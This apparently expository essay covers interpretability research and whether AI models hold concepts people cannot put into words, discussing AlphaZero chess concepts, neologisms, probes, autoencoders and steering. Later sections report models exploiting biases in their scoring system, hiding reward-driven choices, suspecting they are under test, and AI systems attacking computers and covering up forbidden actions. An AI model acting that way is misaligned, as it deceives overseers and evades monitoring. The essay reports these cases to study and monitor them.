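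Wikum and colleagues prove that training can fail even when a small network could do the task. In their imaginary search task, each document has a binary code. Each digit of the right document's code is the parity of a hidden selection of the query's possible keywords. For example, a digit might be 1 if the query contains either "red" or "wool" but not both. A small network with one hidden layer could compute the whole code. But if a learner can use the training data only through averages that may be slightly off, the number of averages it needs to do noticeably better than chance grows exponentially with the number of keywords.

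The task is hard because a nearly correct guess is no better than a random one. If the hidden selection is "red" and "wool", the learner might guess "red", "wool" and "coat". The two parities differ whenever the query contains "coat", which is half the time in this task. The guess is therefore right only half the time, and the learner gets no sign that it is close.

Networks usually learn by gradient descent, which repeatedly changes the weights a little to reduce the average error on a batch of examples. The proof also applies to this method under certain conditions on batch size and arithmetic precision. A learner that can examine individual examples can avoid the problem by treating each one as an equation and quickly solving for the hidden selection, using about twice as many examples as there are keywords. The limit thus comes from the method of learning rather than from the network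 or the task.

Wikum and colleagues acknowledge that the task is contrived and may not resemble real searches. It still shows that we cannot infer what a system can represent from its failure to learn something, even after long training. The perceptron's failure at exclusive-or is different because the four inequalities rule out every setting of its weights.

### Do networks converge on the world?

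If networks with different designs, trained separately on different data, develop the same internal structure, the cause may lie outside their frameworks. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung et al., 2024) proposes that as networks become more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even if some networks learn from pictures and others from text. The name comes from Plato's story of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of real things.

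Two networks may use vectors of different lengths, and the first number in one need not correspond to the first number in the other. Huh and colleagues therefore compared which items have similar vectors in each network. They gave pictures from Wikipedia to vision models and the pictures' captions to language models. For each picture and its caption, they found the nearest neighbours in each model, meaning the items with the most similar vectors. The score is the average share of neighbours that the two models have in common.

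Better language models agreed more with better vision models. Among 78 vision models, those that could do more tasks also agreed more with one another. But the highest score between a language model and a vision model was only about 0.16 out of 1, which means the two shared fewer than two neighbours in ten. This is still far above chance, since two unrelated models would score about 0.01 with ten neighbours per item and 1,024 items. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the gap between 0.16 and 1 is noise or a real difference.

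Huh and colleagues suggest three reasons for convergence. Few representations are good for many tasks, so networks that must do many tasks have fewer options. Larger networks are also more likely to find the best representation if there is one. And networks tend to settle on simple solutions, perhaps more strongly as they get larger. The tasks may reflect the world, but the tendency toward simple solutions comes from the networks, so even if Huh and colleagues are right, the world is not solely responsible for the convergence.

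Huh and colleagues also give a mathematical argument that certain networks would learn the same similarities from pictures as from words. The argument assumes that each picture or description preserves everything about the event it records. Captions clearly do not, and they note that a picture cannot easily convey "I believe in the freedom of speech." When they used more detailed captions, agreement between the models rose, as we would expect from the argument.

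### Removing agreement due to chance

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that common measures of agreement give larger networks higher scores even when the networks are unrelated. One such measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares the similarities between all pairs of items in one network with those in the other. If the vectors representing the items are long and there are few items, two unrelated networks can get a substantial score by chance. Researchers also often compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. For two networks with 30 layers each, this means 900 comparisons, and the highest score among them can be high by chance.

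To correct for both problems, Gröger and colleagues many times shuffled the captions so that they no longer matched the pictures, and each time repeated the whole calculation, including the search for the best pair of layers. The scores for shuffled captions show how much agreement to expect by chance. A real score counts only to the extent that it exceeds nearly all of them.

They applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. It lowered the correlation between a language model's ability and its CKA score from 0.86 to 0.45, and the scores no longer rose systematically with model size. The correlation for the nearest-neighbour measure stayed at about 0.85. The models' representations grew more alike in which items were neighbours, but not in how far apart those neighbours were.

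Gröger and colleagues therefore propose the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, that networks converge on shared relationships between near neighbours. This is a weaker claim than the Platonic one. Two maps might show the same nearest village for each farm but different distances and different locations for the farms within the country. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) make a similar point about the original evidence in *From Plato to Aristotle*. The Platonic hypothesis requires a very strict kind of agreement, but Huh and colleagues mostly measured overlap between neighbours, one of the loosest kinds.

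The corrected results show that networks agree strongly about neighbours but weakly overall, and *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) points out that the interpretation of this contrast remains open. Measures based on neighbours record only which items are closest, whereas CKA also depends on how similar the items are. The contrast may therefore be between relations and distances rather than between near and far. Testing this would require measuring relations and distances separately, both nearby and across the whole set of items. If relations agreed across the whole set too, networks would share more of their overall structure than the Aristotelian hypothesis suggests.

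### Shared data and shared blind spots

Shuffling the captions removes agreement due to chance, but not agreement from a common source. People chose what to photograph and wrote the captions, so a vision model and a language model may agree because both learned what people find worth recording. The models' designs are not independent either. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that developers often want systems that behave like humans, and that available hardware favours some designs.

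There is some direct evidence that training affects agreement. CLIP, a family of vision models trained on captioned pictures, agreed more with language models than other vision models did. The agreement fell after further training to classify pictures. A better test of the world's contribution would train networks with very different designs on data that people had not selected or described.

*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises the more basic objection that before we can say two networks represent the same reality, we need an account of what makes their internal states about one thing rather than another. Without one, their agreement may be only a spurious correlation. The shuffling test makes it unlikely that the shared neighbours are pure coincidence, but it does not show what the networks represent, if anything.

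Agreement can also come from a shared limit. Any number of black-and-white cameras will show the red ball and the green ball as the same grey. We might conclude from their agreement alone that the balls are the same colour. To rule out a shared limit as the source of the agreement, we would need at least one system without that limit.

Agreement among networks also does not show that people can understand the distinctions the networks share. Pierucci and colleagues note that separately trained networks could converge on a distinction for which humans have no adequate concept. The measures of agreement could not reveal this, because they use only the similarities between vectors. A researcher can show that two models place the same ten pictures close together without knowing what the pictures have in common.

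## Chess concepts that grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

People may be able to learn a distinction that a network uses even if nobody has put it into words. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tested this with chess in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*. They searched the program AlphaZero for ideas that did not seem to occur in human play, then used examples to try to teach some of them to four of the world's best players.

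Google DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without using any human games. Its neural network takes a position and produces a probability for each possible move and an estimate of how the game will end. A search program uses these to explore promising continuations. Training then adjusts the network to match the search's choices and the results of the games, so later games are usually a little better.

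AlphaZero still had much in common with human players. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, found that they could predict many human chess concepts accurately from its activations. Schut and colleagues looked for concepts in AlphaZero that human players did not already have.

### Finding concepts as directions

Schut and colleagues define a concept as a unit of knowledge that helps with a task. They assume that each concept corresponds to a direction in the network's activations, and write that direction as a vector with one number for each activation in a layer. The dot product of this vector with the layer's activations for a chess position measures how strongly the concept is present.

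The researchers can find concepts that nobody has named in advance. They start with a position in which AlphaZero's search rated one line of play clearly above another, and look for something in the network's activations that the better line has more of. Suppose a layer had only three activations, which are 4, 1 and 2 after the first move of the better line and 1, 1 and 3 after the first move of the worse line. The vector (1, 0, 0) is a candidate because it gives the better line a score of 4 and the worse line a score of 1. It must also score the better line at least as high as the worse line at each later move, and at least as high as other poor lines that branch off later. For things that good play avoids, such as losing a piece, the researchers reverse the comparison.

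Many vectors may pass, so the computer picks the one whose entries have the smallest total size, ignoring minus signs. This tends to make most of the entries zero. (As published, the conditions would also allow a vector of nothing but zeros, so the program presumably required some gap between the scores.)

The researchers tested the method on concepts that people already have. In an earlier version of the paper, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), the conditions held in 99% of new comparisons for the presence of a particular piece, 92% for strategic themes, and only 76% for concepts taken from Stockfish, another chess program.

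### New to human play, and teachable to a network

The researchers looked for concepts only in positions where the finished AlphaZero and a slightly weaker earlier version chose different moves, to find ideas it had learned late. They compared 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games with the same number from human games. In one layer near the end of the network, the activations for the human positions varied in 7,857 independent directions, and those for AlphaZero's positions in 8,269. They tried to rebuild each concept's vector from the main directions in each set, and kept the concept only if AlphaZero's directions always gave the better match.

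This shows that a concept is more typical of AlphaZero's games than of human games. It doesn't quite show that the concept is new to people, because a grandmaster might know an idea but rarely get a chance to use it.

They also required that another network be able to learn each concept. For each one, they collected example positions, called prototypes, and chose an earlier version of AlphaZero as the student. They used the latest version that chose the same move as the finished program on fewer than 20% of the prototypes. They trained the student to match the finished program on some of the prototypes and tested it on the rest. They trained other students on random positions from AlphaZero's games instead.

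In the cases the paper reports, students improved much faster with prototypes than with random positions. Fifty passes through a small set of prototypes improved them as much as 10,000 to 250,000 rounds of training by self-play. The teachability filter removed 97.6% of the candidate concepts, and the novelty filter removed 27.1% of the rest. Only 17 or 18 of every thousand candidates would pass both.

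### Before and after seeing AlphaZero's moves

The earlier version of the paper names the players as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, but does not link results to individual players. Each player worked on three or four concepts, which differed between players. They spent two hours choosing moves in about four positions per concept, then an hour studying the same positions with AlphaZero's preferred moves and continuations. They then had two hours for a new set of positions illustrating the same concepts. The researchers split the positions between the two sets at random.

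An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move, unless the player's written comments gave the wrong reason for it.

| Player | Correct before | Correct after | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |

(The paper gives the fourth player's gain as 6 points, which would be right for 7 out of 16.) Together, the players went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24 out of 51, or from 25% to 47%. They did better on eight of the thirteen concepts, the same on three and worse on two.

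Schut and colleagues report a statistically significant average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. That standard error can't be right, because each concept's change is a whole number, and eight increases, three zeros and two decreases that average 0.85 must have a standard error of at least 0.3. The gain is therefore less than three standard errors above zero, rather than the seven implied by the reported figure. It could still be significant, but the evidence is much weaker than Schut and colleagues suggest.

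### A bishop that takes a detour

In one puzzle, White has to choose a ninth move. The grandmaster moved a bishop straight to e3, a natural way to bring it into play. AlphaZero moved it to g5 instead. Black can chase it away by pushing a pawn to h6, and the bishop then goes to e3 anyway. The only difference seems to be that Black's pawn is now on h6.

The pawn on h6 matters a few moves later. In one continuation, White gives up the queen, usually valued at nine points, for a knight and a bishop worth six together, and then keeps bringing out pieces. White stands better because Black's king is vulnerable with the pawn on h6, and the same sacrifice would lose without the pawn.

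After seeing AlphaZero's lines, the grandmaster called the move "clever as it provokes h6" and added that Black's pawn on h6 would help White open lines by advancing a pawn. In another puzzle on the same concept, AlphaZero makes a quiet queen move that prepares to push a pawn away from its own king, which the grandmaster described as "not natural". The grandmaster solved none of the concept's four puzzles before the lesson and two of four new ones afterwards.

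The player could explain the moves, but it is harder to say what the puzzles had in common. Schut and colleagues suggest that the concept uses tactics against the opponent's weaknesses to gain long-term advantages and restrict the opponent's plans. That description would fit many good chess moves, and they acknowledge that it may not capture the concept fully. Their method produces no written descriptions, and the players never saw any labels. The comments the researchers published are about particular moves, and none defines a concept. The players may therefore have learned to use a concept that neither they nor the researchers could state. This is a little like the ineffable knowledge Moore described, although perhaps nobody has found the right words yet.

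The parts of the bishop plan were familiar, since players have long provoked pawn weaknesses and sacrificed queens, but the combination surprised the grandmaster. Schut and colleagues count both knowledge that people lack and new ways of reasoning with existing knowledge as superhuman knowledge. If the players learned only to combine ideas they already had, their framework could have represented the plan all along, and they had not come across it.

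### What the missing control leaves open

The study had no comparison group that solved both sets of puzzles without seeing AlphaZero's moves in between. Schut (2025) also points out in her doctoral thesis, *How Machine Learning Models Encode Knowledge*, that nobody tested the players on a concept they had not studied, so they may have learned only to look for the sort of move a chess program would play. She replies that top players already work with such programs all the time, and that learning this would be useful anyway. It would be useful, but would not show that they had learned the particular concepts. The experiments with networks did include a comparison, and student networks taught with one concept's prototypes also got better at random positions.

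With so few puzzles per concept, the second set may also have been easier by chance. But the scores may understate what the players learned, because in the final phase they often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments and then chose another.

The scores also measure agreement with AlphaZero, which is not always the same as playing well. In one puzzle, AlphaZero forces an immediate draw in a position where playing on would also lead to a draw against a perfect opponent. The grandmaster objected that Black could play on without risk and hope for a mistake, and called AlphaZero's choice "practically definitely a wrong move".

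### New words for machine concepts

The chess study managed without words for the concepts by showing examples to people who are very good at learning from them. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue that people need new words, or neologisms, to understand AI systems. (Kim also worked on the chess study.) Without words such as "fork" and "pin", chess players' discussions would be very long-winded. Using a new word instead of the human one may also help researchers remember that something they find in a network can differ from the human concept it resembles.

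The title of Hewitt and colleagues' paper overstates their argument. They respond to the objection that existing words are enough by saying that ordinary language may be able to describe any concept, but the description may be long and cumbersome. We could manage without the word "house", but we would have to describe a house each time and could not easily form words like "houseboat". On this view, new words overcome a practical limit, much as number words may help people keep track of quantities.

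*Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues, 2025) tried the idea on Gemma 3 4B, a small Google language model. For example, the new word "florp" might mean "one sentence long".

1. The researchers add "florp" to the model's vocabulary. The model represents every word or part of a word with an embedding, and "florp" starts with a copy of the embedding for an unrelated word, such as "accurate".
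2. They collect questions followed by "Give me a florp answer", and pair each with a one-sentence answer and an ordinary long one. Training adjusts the embedding of "florp" to make answers like the short ones more likely. Nothing else in the model changes.
3. They ask the model what "florp" means, either by requesting synonyms or by asking what florp answers are like. They call its reply a self-verbalization.
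4. They put the synonym or description in place of "florp" and check whether the model's answers change in the same way. They call this plug-in evaluation.

The third step is surprising because the training examples contain no definitions. After training on wrong answers, the model described the answers associated with the new word as incomplete or incoherent and "like a digital shrug".

The table shows how far each method moved the model from its usual behaviour towards that of the training examples. For instance, the model normally wrote about 43 sentences and the one-sentence examples averaged 1.2, so an average of 22 sentences would score about 50%.

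| Concept | New word | Long description | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| One sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusal | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 39% |

A stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, wrote the long descriptions by summarising Gemma's replies to twelve questions, so Gemma did not produce them alone. A high score also does not guarantee that a description is accurate. The description for wrong answers included instructions to reply with random words or strings of characters, and using it made the model's answers even worse than the training examples.

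### "Give me a lack answer"

In an early experiment, Gemma gave "lack" as a synonym for the new word that meant one-sentence answers. The researchers thought this was a failure, but when they asked for "a lack answer", the average length of Gemma's answers fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. Part of its tiramisu recipe read "Mascarpone. Coffee. Ladyfingers. Repeat." The word also worked on Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose median answer fell from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call such words machine-only synonyms because they look unrelated to people but have the same effect on a model. *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, a blog post about the work, reports that "lack" even matched the terse tone of the examples better than asking for a single sentence did.

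Some of the other odd synonyms may be leftovers from the new words' starting points. For short answers, Gemma suggested "exact", "precise", "accurate" and "identical", and the new word had started as a copy of "accurate". Asking for an "accurate" answer already closed 27% of the gap. Similarly, the word for flattery started as "single", and its synonyms included "unmatched", "unrivaled" and "unique". "Lack" is a better example because it has no such connection with "accurate", though a person might guess that a "lack answer" would leave a lot out.

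People chose the seven concepts in the table, and all of them have ordinary English descriptions. The results show that Gemma can often describe in English something it has learned from examples, but they don't show that it could do so for a concept that English lacks. According to the blog post, nobody yet knows under what conditions self-verbalization works.

Two other experiments come closer to a machine's own concepts. In one, the researchers trained a word on answers to which Gemini assigned a higher probability than a reference answer. Gemma produced such answers 67% of the time when asked with the new word, compared with 28% when given five examples in the prompt. In the other, which the position paper describes, they trained a word on answers that Gemma itself had rated highly. Asking for "extremely" good answers in this sense produced an average rating of 3.8 out of 5, while asking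 for "extremely not" good ones produced 3.2, often because the model refused to answer.

In both cases, people can state exactly how the researchers selected the examples without knowing what the examples have in common. They can use the new word to ask for more examples, but the word alone is only a label, like "Omega". To understand it, they would need either a description that passes the plug-in test and makes sense to them, or enough examples to learn the pattern themselves, as the grandmasters may have done.

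### The concepts that nobody tried to teach

If the grandmasters did learn AlphaZero's concepts, they had lacked the right examples, and the concepts were not beyond them in principle. By the incommunicability test, something a teacher can convey is not ineffable, even if the teacher uses chess positions instead of sentences. The two concepts on which scores fell don't show a limit in principle either, because an hour with about four examples of each is very little practice, and unlimited practice might have helped.

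We cannot tell from this study how many of AlphaZero's concepts people could learn, because the researchers had already discarded 97.6% of the candidates. The discarded concepts may still be teachable. Schut and colleagues attribute that figure to the rule for choosing a student, which had to be a version of AlphaZero that rarely agreed with the finished program. Many concepts may have been discarded because earlier versions already knew them, and others because they applied to only one position. The method would also have missed any concept that does not correspond to a single direction in the activations.

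It is uncertain how well the filter predicts what people can learn. The student was an earlier version of the same network, and Schut notes that teaching a concept to a network may be quite different from teaching it to a person. A grandmaster might understand an idea that the student could not learn, or fail to understand one that the student learned easily. To test this, researchers would have to give grandmasters some of the concepts that networks had failed to learn, along with puzzles on concepts that the players had not studied.

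## What tools for reading a language model recover

People can be unable to observe what a model represents for different reasons. They may lack access to its activations, like a customer who only exchanges messages with a chatbot. They may have the activations but be unable to sort them into meaningful parts. Or they may have found a meaningful part but be unable to put its meaning into words. The researchers who searched AlphaZero for new chess concepts could read all of its activations, so lack of access was not their obstacle.

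Developers can read every activation of their own models, but they have difficulty sorting the activations into meaningful parts and naming those parts. Sorting is hard because a language model may represent something by a pattern across thousands of activations, each of which also belongs to many other patterns. In the three-pixel camera, by contrast, each pixel represented the light in one place.

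### Probes

A probe is a small classifier that looks for a distinction people have already chosen.

1. Researchers collect examples and label them, for instance as true or false.
2. They run the model on each example and record its activations at some layer.
3. They train the probe, often little more than a perceptron with the activations as its inputs, to tell the labels apart.
4. They test the probe on examples they had held back.

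In *When Language Describes the Impossible*, Lee (2026) used probes to study how Gemma 3 4B, the model that learned the word "florp", handles incoherent statements. Lee began with 17 contradictions, paradoxes and other philosophical puzzles, reworded each three times, and wrote one coherent statement to match each original. For example, Lee paired a figure that is both a perfect square and a perfect circle with a square drawn inside a circle. The model had to classify the resulting 85 statements as coherent, contradictory, paradoxical or underdetermined.

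It gave the expected answer for only 47 of the 85 statements. It called 58 statements paradoxes, including half of the plain contradictions and nearly half of the coherent statements. Its balanced accuracy at telling coherent statements from the rest was 0.67. This is the average of its accuracy on the two groups, so always answering "not coherent" would score 0.5, even though that answer is right for 68 statements.

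A probe at layer 18 reached 0.79, using activations from just before the model began to answer. Lee tested each probe on puzzles that did not appear in its training data in any wording. Classifiers that used only the words or the length of a statement scored no higher than 0.54, so the probe's score probably did not come from vocabulary alone.

Lee warns against concluding that the model represents impossibility, because people chose the categories and the statements in them do not all go wrong in the same way. A square circle contradicts itself, but a ship whose planks have all been replaced only raises a question about identity. The model's mistakes suggest that it may represent something broader, such as whether a statement is hard to interpret in an ordinary way. Lee also wrote all the coherent statements as controls, so the probe may have detected some difference in how they were written.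 None of the categories was for statements that are merely false, so the study cannot show whether the model distinguishes these from statements that could not be true.

A probe can succeed even if the model represents a different distinction from the one the labels mark. Suppose a network represents only whether an animal has fur, and we train a probe for mammals on dogs, cats, frogs and trout. The probe will classify these animals correctly but get dolphins wrong, because they have no fur. Success also does not show that the model uses the information. A probe can't find a distinction that nobody thought to label. Pierucci and colleagues point out that methods starting from human labels are especially good at finding the distinctions that people and models share.

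### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder splits activations into parts, called features, without using labels. It can find more features than there are activations, because features can overlap. Suppose a layer has two activations and three features, which add (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87) to them. If the activations are (0.5, 0.87), the first two features may each be present once. But the three vectors add up to zero, so the same activations could also come from the first two each being present twice and the third once. A sparse autoencoder favours the explanation with fewer features.

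1. One part of the autoencoder turns a layer's activations into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero. Each number is the strength of one feature.
2. Another part rebuilds the activations by adding up the features' vectors in those amounts.
3. Training makes the rebuilt activations more like the originals while keeping the number of active features small.
4. Researchers, or another model, read the passages in which a feature is most active and give it a name.

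The autoencoder that Lee used turns 2,560 activations into 16,384 features, of which about 11 were active for an average statement. One feature was active for three of the 32 paradoxes and for no other statement. This doesn't show that the feature represents paradox, because three statements can easily share a turn of phrase, and Lee treats it only as a candidate for further study. Anthropic likewise says that sparse autoencoders and similar tools need interpretation.

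Researchers can test how much an autoencoder misses by replacing a model's original activations with the rebuilt ones and measuring how much worse the model gets at predicting the next word. In *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, a series of comments on the forum LessWrong, Bushnaq (2024) estimated this effect for the best autoencoders of the time. Replacing the activations at just one layer usually reduced a model's performance to about that of one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power.

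Researchers often reported much more reassuring figures. Suppose a model's prediction error is normally 2.0, but rises to 2.3 with the rebuilt activations and to 12 if someone replaces the activations with zeros. The autoencoder then seems to preserve 97% of the model's performance. But a good model improves very slowly with more training, so lowering the error from 2.3 to 2.0 may have taken most of the computing power used to train it. Bushnaq adds that an autoencoder could miss half of a model's features, or even nine in ten, and increase the error only slightly. These are rough extrapolations from 2024, and newer autoencoders may leave less unexplained.

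Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, used a model's individual neurons as the parts, an alternative that needs no extra training. Each neuron adds a fixed vector to the model's activations, in an amount that depends on the context. The neurons they selected generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The method helps more with sorting text than with naming what each neuron responds to, which people still have to work out.

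### Steering a model along a direction

If a direction in the activations represents a behaviour, pushing the activations along it should change how the model behaves. One common method starts with questions that each have two answers, one that shows the behaviour and one that does not. Researchers subtract the activations for the second answer from those for the first, and average these differences over many questions. The result is a steering vector, which they add to the activations while the model answers new questions.

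Steering often works on average, but on some questions it does nothing or has the opposite effect. Braun (2025) investigated the cause in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, using 36 sets of questions about the behaviour and personality of Llama 2, an older Meta model. Steering was more reliable when the differences for individual questions pointed in similar directions. For example, differences of (3, 1) and (3, −1) average to (3, 0), which is close to both, while (1, 3) and (1, −3) average to (1, 0), which is close to neither.

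Braun concludes that steering fails when a model does not represent a behaviour along a roughly straight line. Pierucci and colleagues cite a separate study that found representations of the days of the week arranged in a circle. On a circle, the step from Monday to Tuesday points in a different direction from the step from Thursday to Friday, and if the days are evenly spaced, all seven steps average to zero. A model could therefore represent "one day later" without having a steering vector for it.

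The same failure could also come from the label. If people use one word for several behaviours that the model represents separately, the differences will also point in different directions. In both cases, a steering vector can have a readable name that matches nothing the model represents. A vector that works may not be the only one. Braun found that different ways of writing the training questions produced vectors that pointed in different directions but worked about equally well.

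### Turning activations into text

Natural Language Autoencoders (NLAs) replace the list of features with a written description. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues train them as follows:

1. They take the activations at one layer of a model, at one point in a text.
2. A copy of the model, the verbalizer, receives these activations in place of a word and writes a description of a few hundred words at most.
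3. A second, shortened copy, the reconstructor, sees only the description and tries to rebuild the activations.
4. Training rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that lead to accurate reconstructions, and also makes the reconstructor better at using them.

They score an NLA by comparing its errors with those of a system that always guesses the average activations:

score = 1 − (average squared error of the reconstruction) / (average squared distance from the average activations)

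A score of 0 means the descriptions are no help, and 1 means the reconstruction is perfect. The finished NLAs scored between 0.6 and 0.8, so their reconstructions missed 20–40% of the variation in the activations.

This does not mean that 20–40% of what the model represents is beyond words. The descriptions are short, and scores were still rising slowly with more training. The score also counts all variation equally, whether or not the model uses it. In Lee's study, one direction at layer 12 accounted for 92% of the variation but reflected little more than the overall size of the activations. NLAs avoid that particular problem by scaling all activations to the same size, but a small part of the variation could still greatly affect what the model does.

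A higher score would not guarantee that people could understand the descriptions either. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first train the verbalizer on ordinary summaries of text. When they skipped this step in early experiments, some verbalizers began to write garbled text, yet their scores rose because the reconstructor could still use it. The finished NLAs do not seem to rely on such a hidden code, because their scores fell only slightly when the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their bullet points or translated them into French.

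### When the description is wrong

NLAs often produce false claims. Given a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a source that the passage never mentioned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that descriptions were more often right about the general theme than about details, and that a claim was more likely to be true if it also appeared in the descriptions for neighbouring words. But they could check only claims about the model's input text, and these patterns may not hold for claims about the model's internal state.

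Researchers can test a description of a model's activations indirectly by changing it. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", which the model normally followed with a line ending in "rabbit". The description of the activations at the end of the first line already mentioned a rabbit. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the description, had the reconstructor turn both versions into activations, and shifted the model's activations along the difference between them. About half the time, the model switched to the new rhyme.

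Since the new description included the word "mouse", the push may just have made that word more likely. A second experiment avoids this problem. The researchers asked the model for a random odd number, but its instructions also included a formula that rewarded even ones. The model nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and pushed the model along the difference between the two versions, it became much more likely to give an odd number. This is better evidence that the description had captured something the model was using.

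NLAs can also help people find the cause of strange behaviour. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. Russian appeared in the NLAs' descriptions long before the model wrote any, which led Fraser-Taliente and colleagues to suspect the training data. They found training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language.

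Another use is to find out whether a model suspects it is being tested. The researchers took descriptions from 50 random points in each of the model's responses and flagged the response if any description mentioned a test. They flagged more than 5% of responses in 10 of 16 evaluations, and in 7 of those 10 the model never wrote that it was being tested. They also flagged 2 of 50 ordinary coding sessions, both of which were about designing tests. Rewriting the test questions to be more realistic generally lowered the share of flagged responses. However, this share does not measure how strongly the model suspects a test. In one evaluation, the model wrote about its suspicions more often than the descriptions revealed them.

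Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also compared NLAs with sparse autoencoders. Other researchers had trained a model to exploit known biases in the system that scored its answers, for example by putting chocolate in recipes. AI agents investigating the model could discover this with an NLA, even without access to the training data, but sparse autoencoders did not reliably help them. The autoencoders had features for particular biases, such as chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea that the scoring system was biased.

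The verbalizer had started as a copy of the model under investigation, so some of what it wrote about the biases may have come from its own weights rather than from the activations. This would still help an investigator, but it would make the description a less direct reading of what the model was representing at that moment. The layer also mattered, since an NLA for a later layer mentioned individual biases but not the scoring system.

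### The Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens, which Anthropic introduced in July 2026, interprets activations by the words they are likely to lead to. A Jacobian is a table of the rates at which a network's later numbers change when its earlier numbers change slightly. The lens averages these tables over many positions in text to get one table for each layer. For example, if raising an activation by 0.1 raises the model's later score for the word "rabbit" by 0.3 in one passage and by 0.1 in another, the rates are 3 and 1, and their average is 2. Researchers can then apply a layer's table to new activations from that layer to see which words score highest.

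If an activation makes a word more likely in some passages and less likely in others, its average effect may be close to zero, and the lens will miss the connection. Some positions also add enough noise to spoil the average. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version that sorts activations into groups, calculates a table for each group, and gives little weight to groups that produce poor readings. It found the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning more reliably, though they present this as an early result. The improved lens still uses a single table for each layer, so it can still miss a word whose connection with an activation varies from passage to passage.

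Anthropic uses the name J-space for the patterns that the lens finds, and compares them to the contents of conscious thought. Bergmann (2026), in *What Anthropic's J-space research means for the future of AI*, explains that this is an analogy and that Anthropic does not claim its models are conscious as people are. The J-space contains only part of a model's activity. Pierucci and colleagues suggest that comparing this part with the rest could show how much of a model's internal organisation is directly accessible to language.

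But that would measure what the model is ready to put into words, not what people could say about it. Scientists can describe in detail what the cells in the retina do, even though people can't report what their own are doing. Activity outside the J-space may be equally easy to describe once someone has worked out what it does. A word from the lens may also explain little to people, as "lack" did when Gemma offered it as a synonym.

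### From full explanation to monitoring

For years, Anthropic's interpretability team mainly aimed to explain neural networks completely, by dividing them into understandable components and describing how these work together. In December 2026, Lindsey announced that the team now prioritizes work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. A complete explanation had proved difficult, while turning activations into text was going better. Google DeepMind's team had described a similar move away from full reverse-engineering a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

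Lindsey also gives practical reasons for the change. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. AI systems have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Investigators of such incidents need to know what the model was representing when it acted, even if they cannot explain the whole model.

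Anthropic already uses tools that turn activations into text as a basis for monitoring models in use, but Lindsey says they are not yet reliable enough to be the main safeguard. People can check a warning from such a monitor by other means, as they did with the Russian answers. The absence of a warning is harder to interpret, because the problem may be in the part of the activations that the description leaves out.

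## Whether a model could use distinctions no person can grasp

When a tool turns activations into text, the part it leaves out may be ordinary, or it may include distinctions for which people have no words. In *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics*, the philosophers Cappelen and Dever imagine a community whose members have begun to die younger for no obvious reason. Researchers give an AI system hospital records, weather data, crime reports and traffic records, and it identifies a crucial factor that is present in some patients, a flock of migratory birds and a recent high-pressure system. The factor may be an unnoticed disease, in which case people need only a name for it. Or it may fit none of their categories, so that they do not know what sort of thing to look for.

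Cappelen and Dever call this alien content, and their other examples are stranger. A map-making system that could redesign its own methods might change the geometry and symbols of its maps until nobody could recognise them as maps. A chatbot might write good English sentences and use them to express something that is neither true nor false, such as a constraint on probabilities.

### Which kinds could be beyond people in principle

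Eklund sorts these possibilities into odd predicates, unfamiliar kinds of expression, and contents without truth conditions. An example of an odd predicate is the philosopher Nelson Goodman's "grue", which covers green things observed before a certain date and blue things not observed by then. "Bleen" swaps the colours. Someone who grew up with both words could define "green" as "grue and observed before the date, or bleen and not observed before then", and would think "green" was the odd compound. Since speakers of either vocabulary can define the other's words, grue-like predicates are not a limit in principle, though a definition with a million clauses would be a limit in practice.

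Cappelen and Dever also consider a predicate that no combination of human words can express. People might still learn it from examples, as the grandmasters may have learned some of AlphaZero's ideas. The predicate would be beyond people in principle only if they could not learn it even with unlimited practice.

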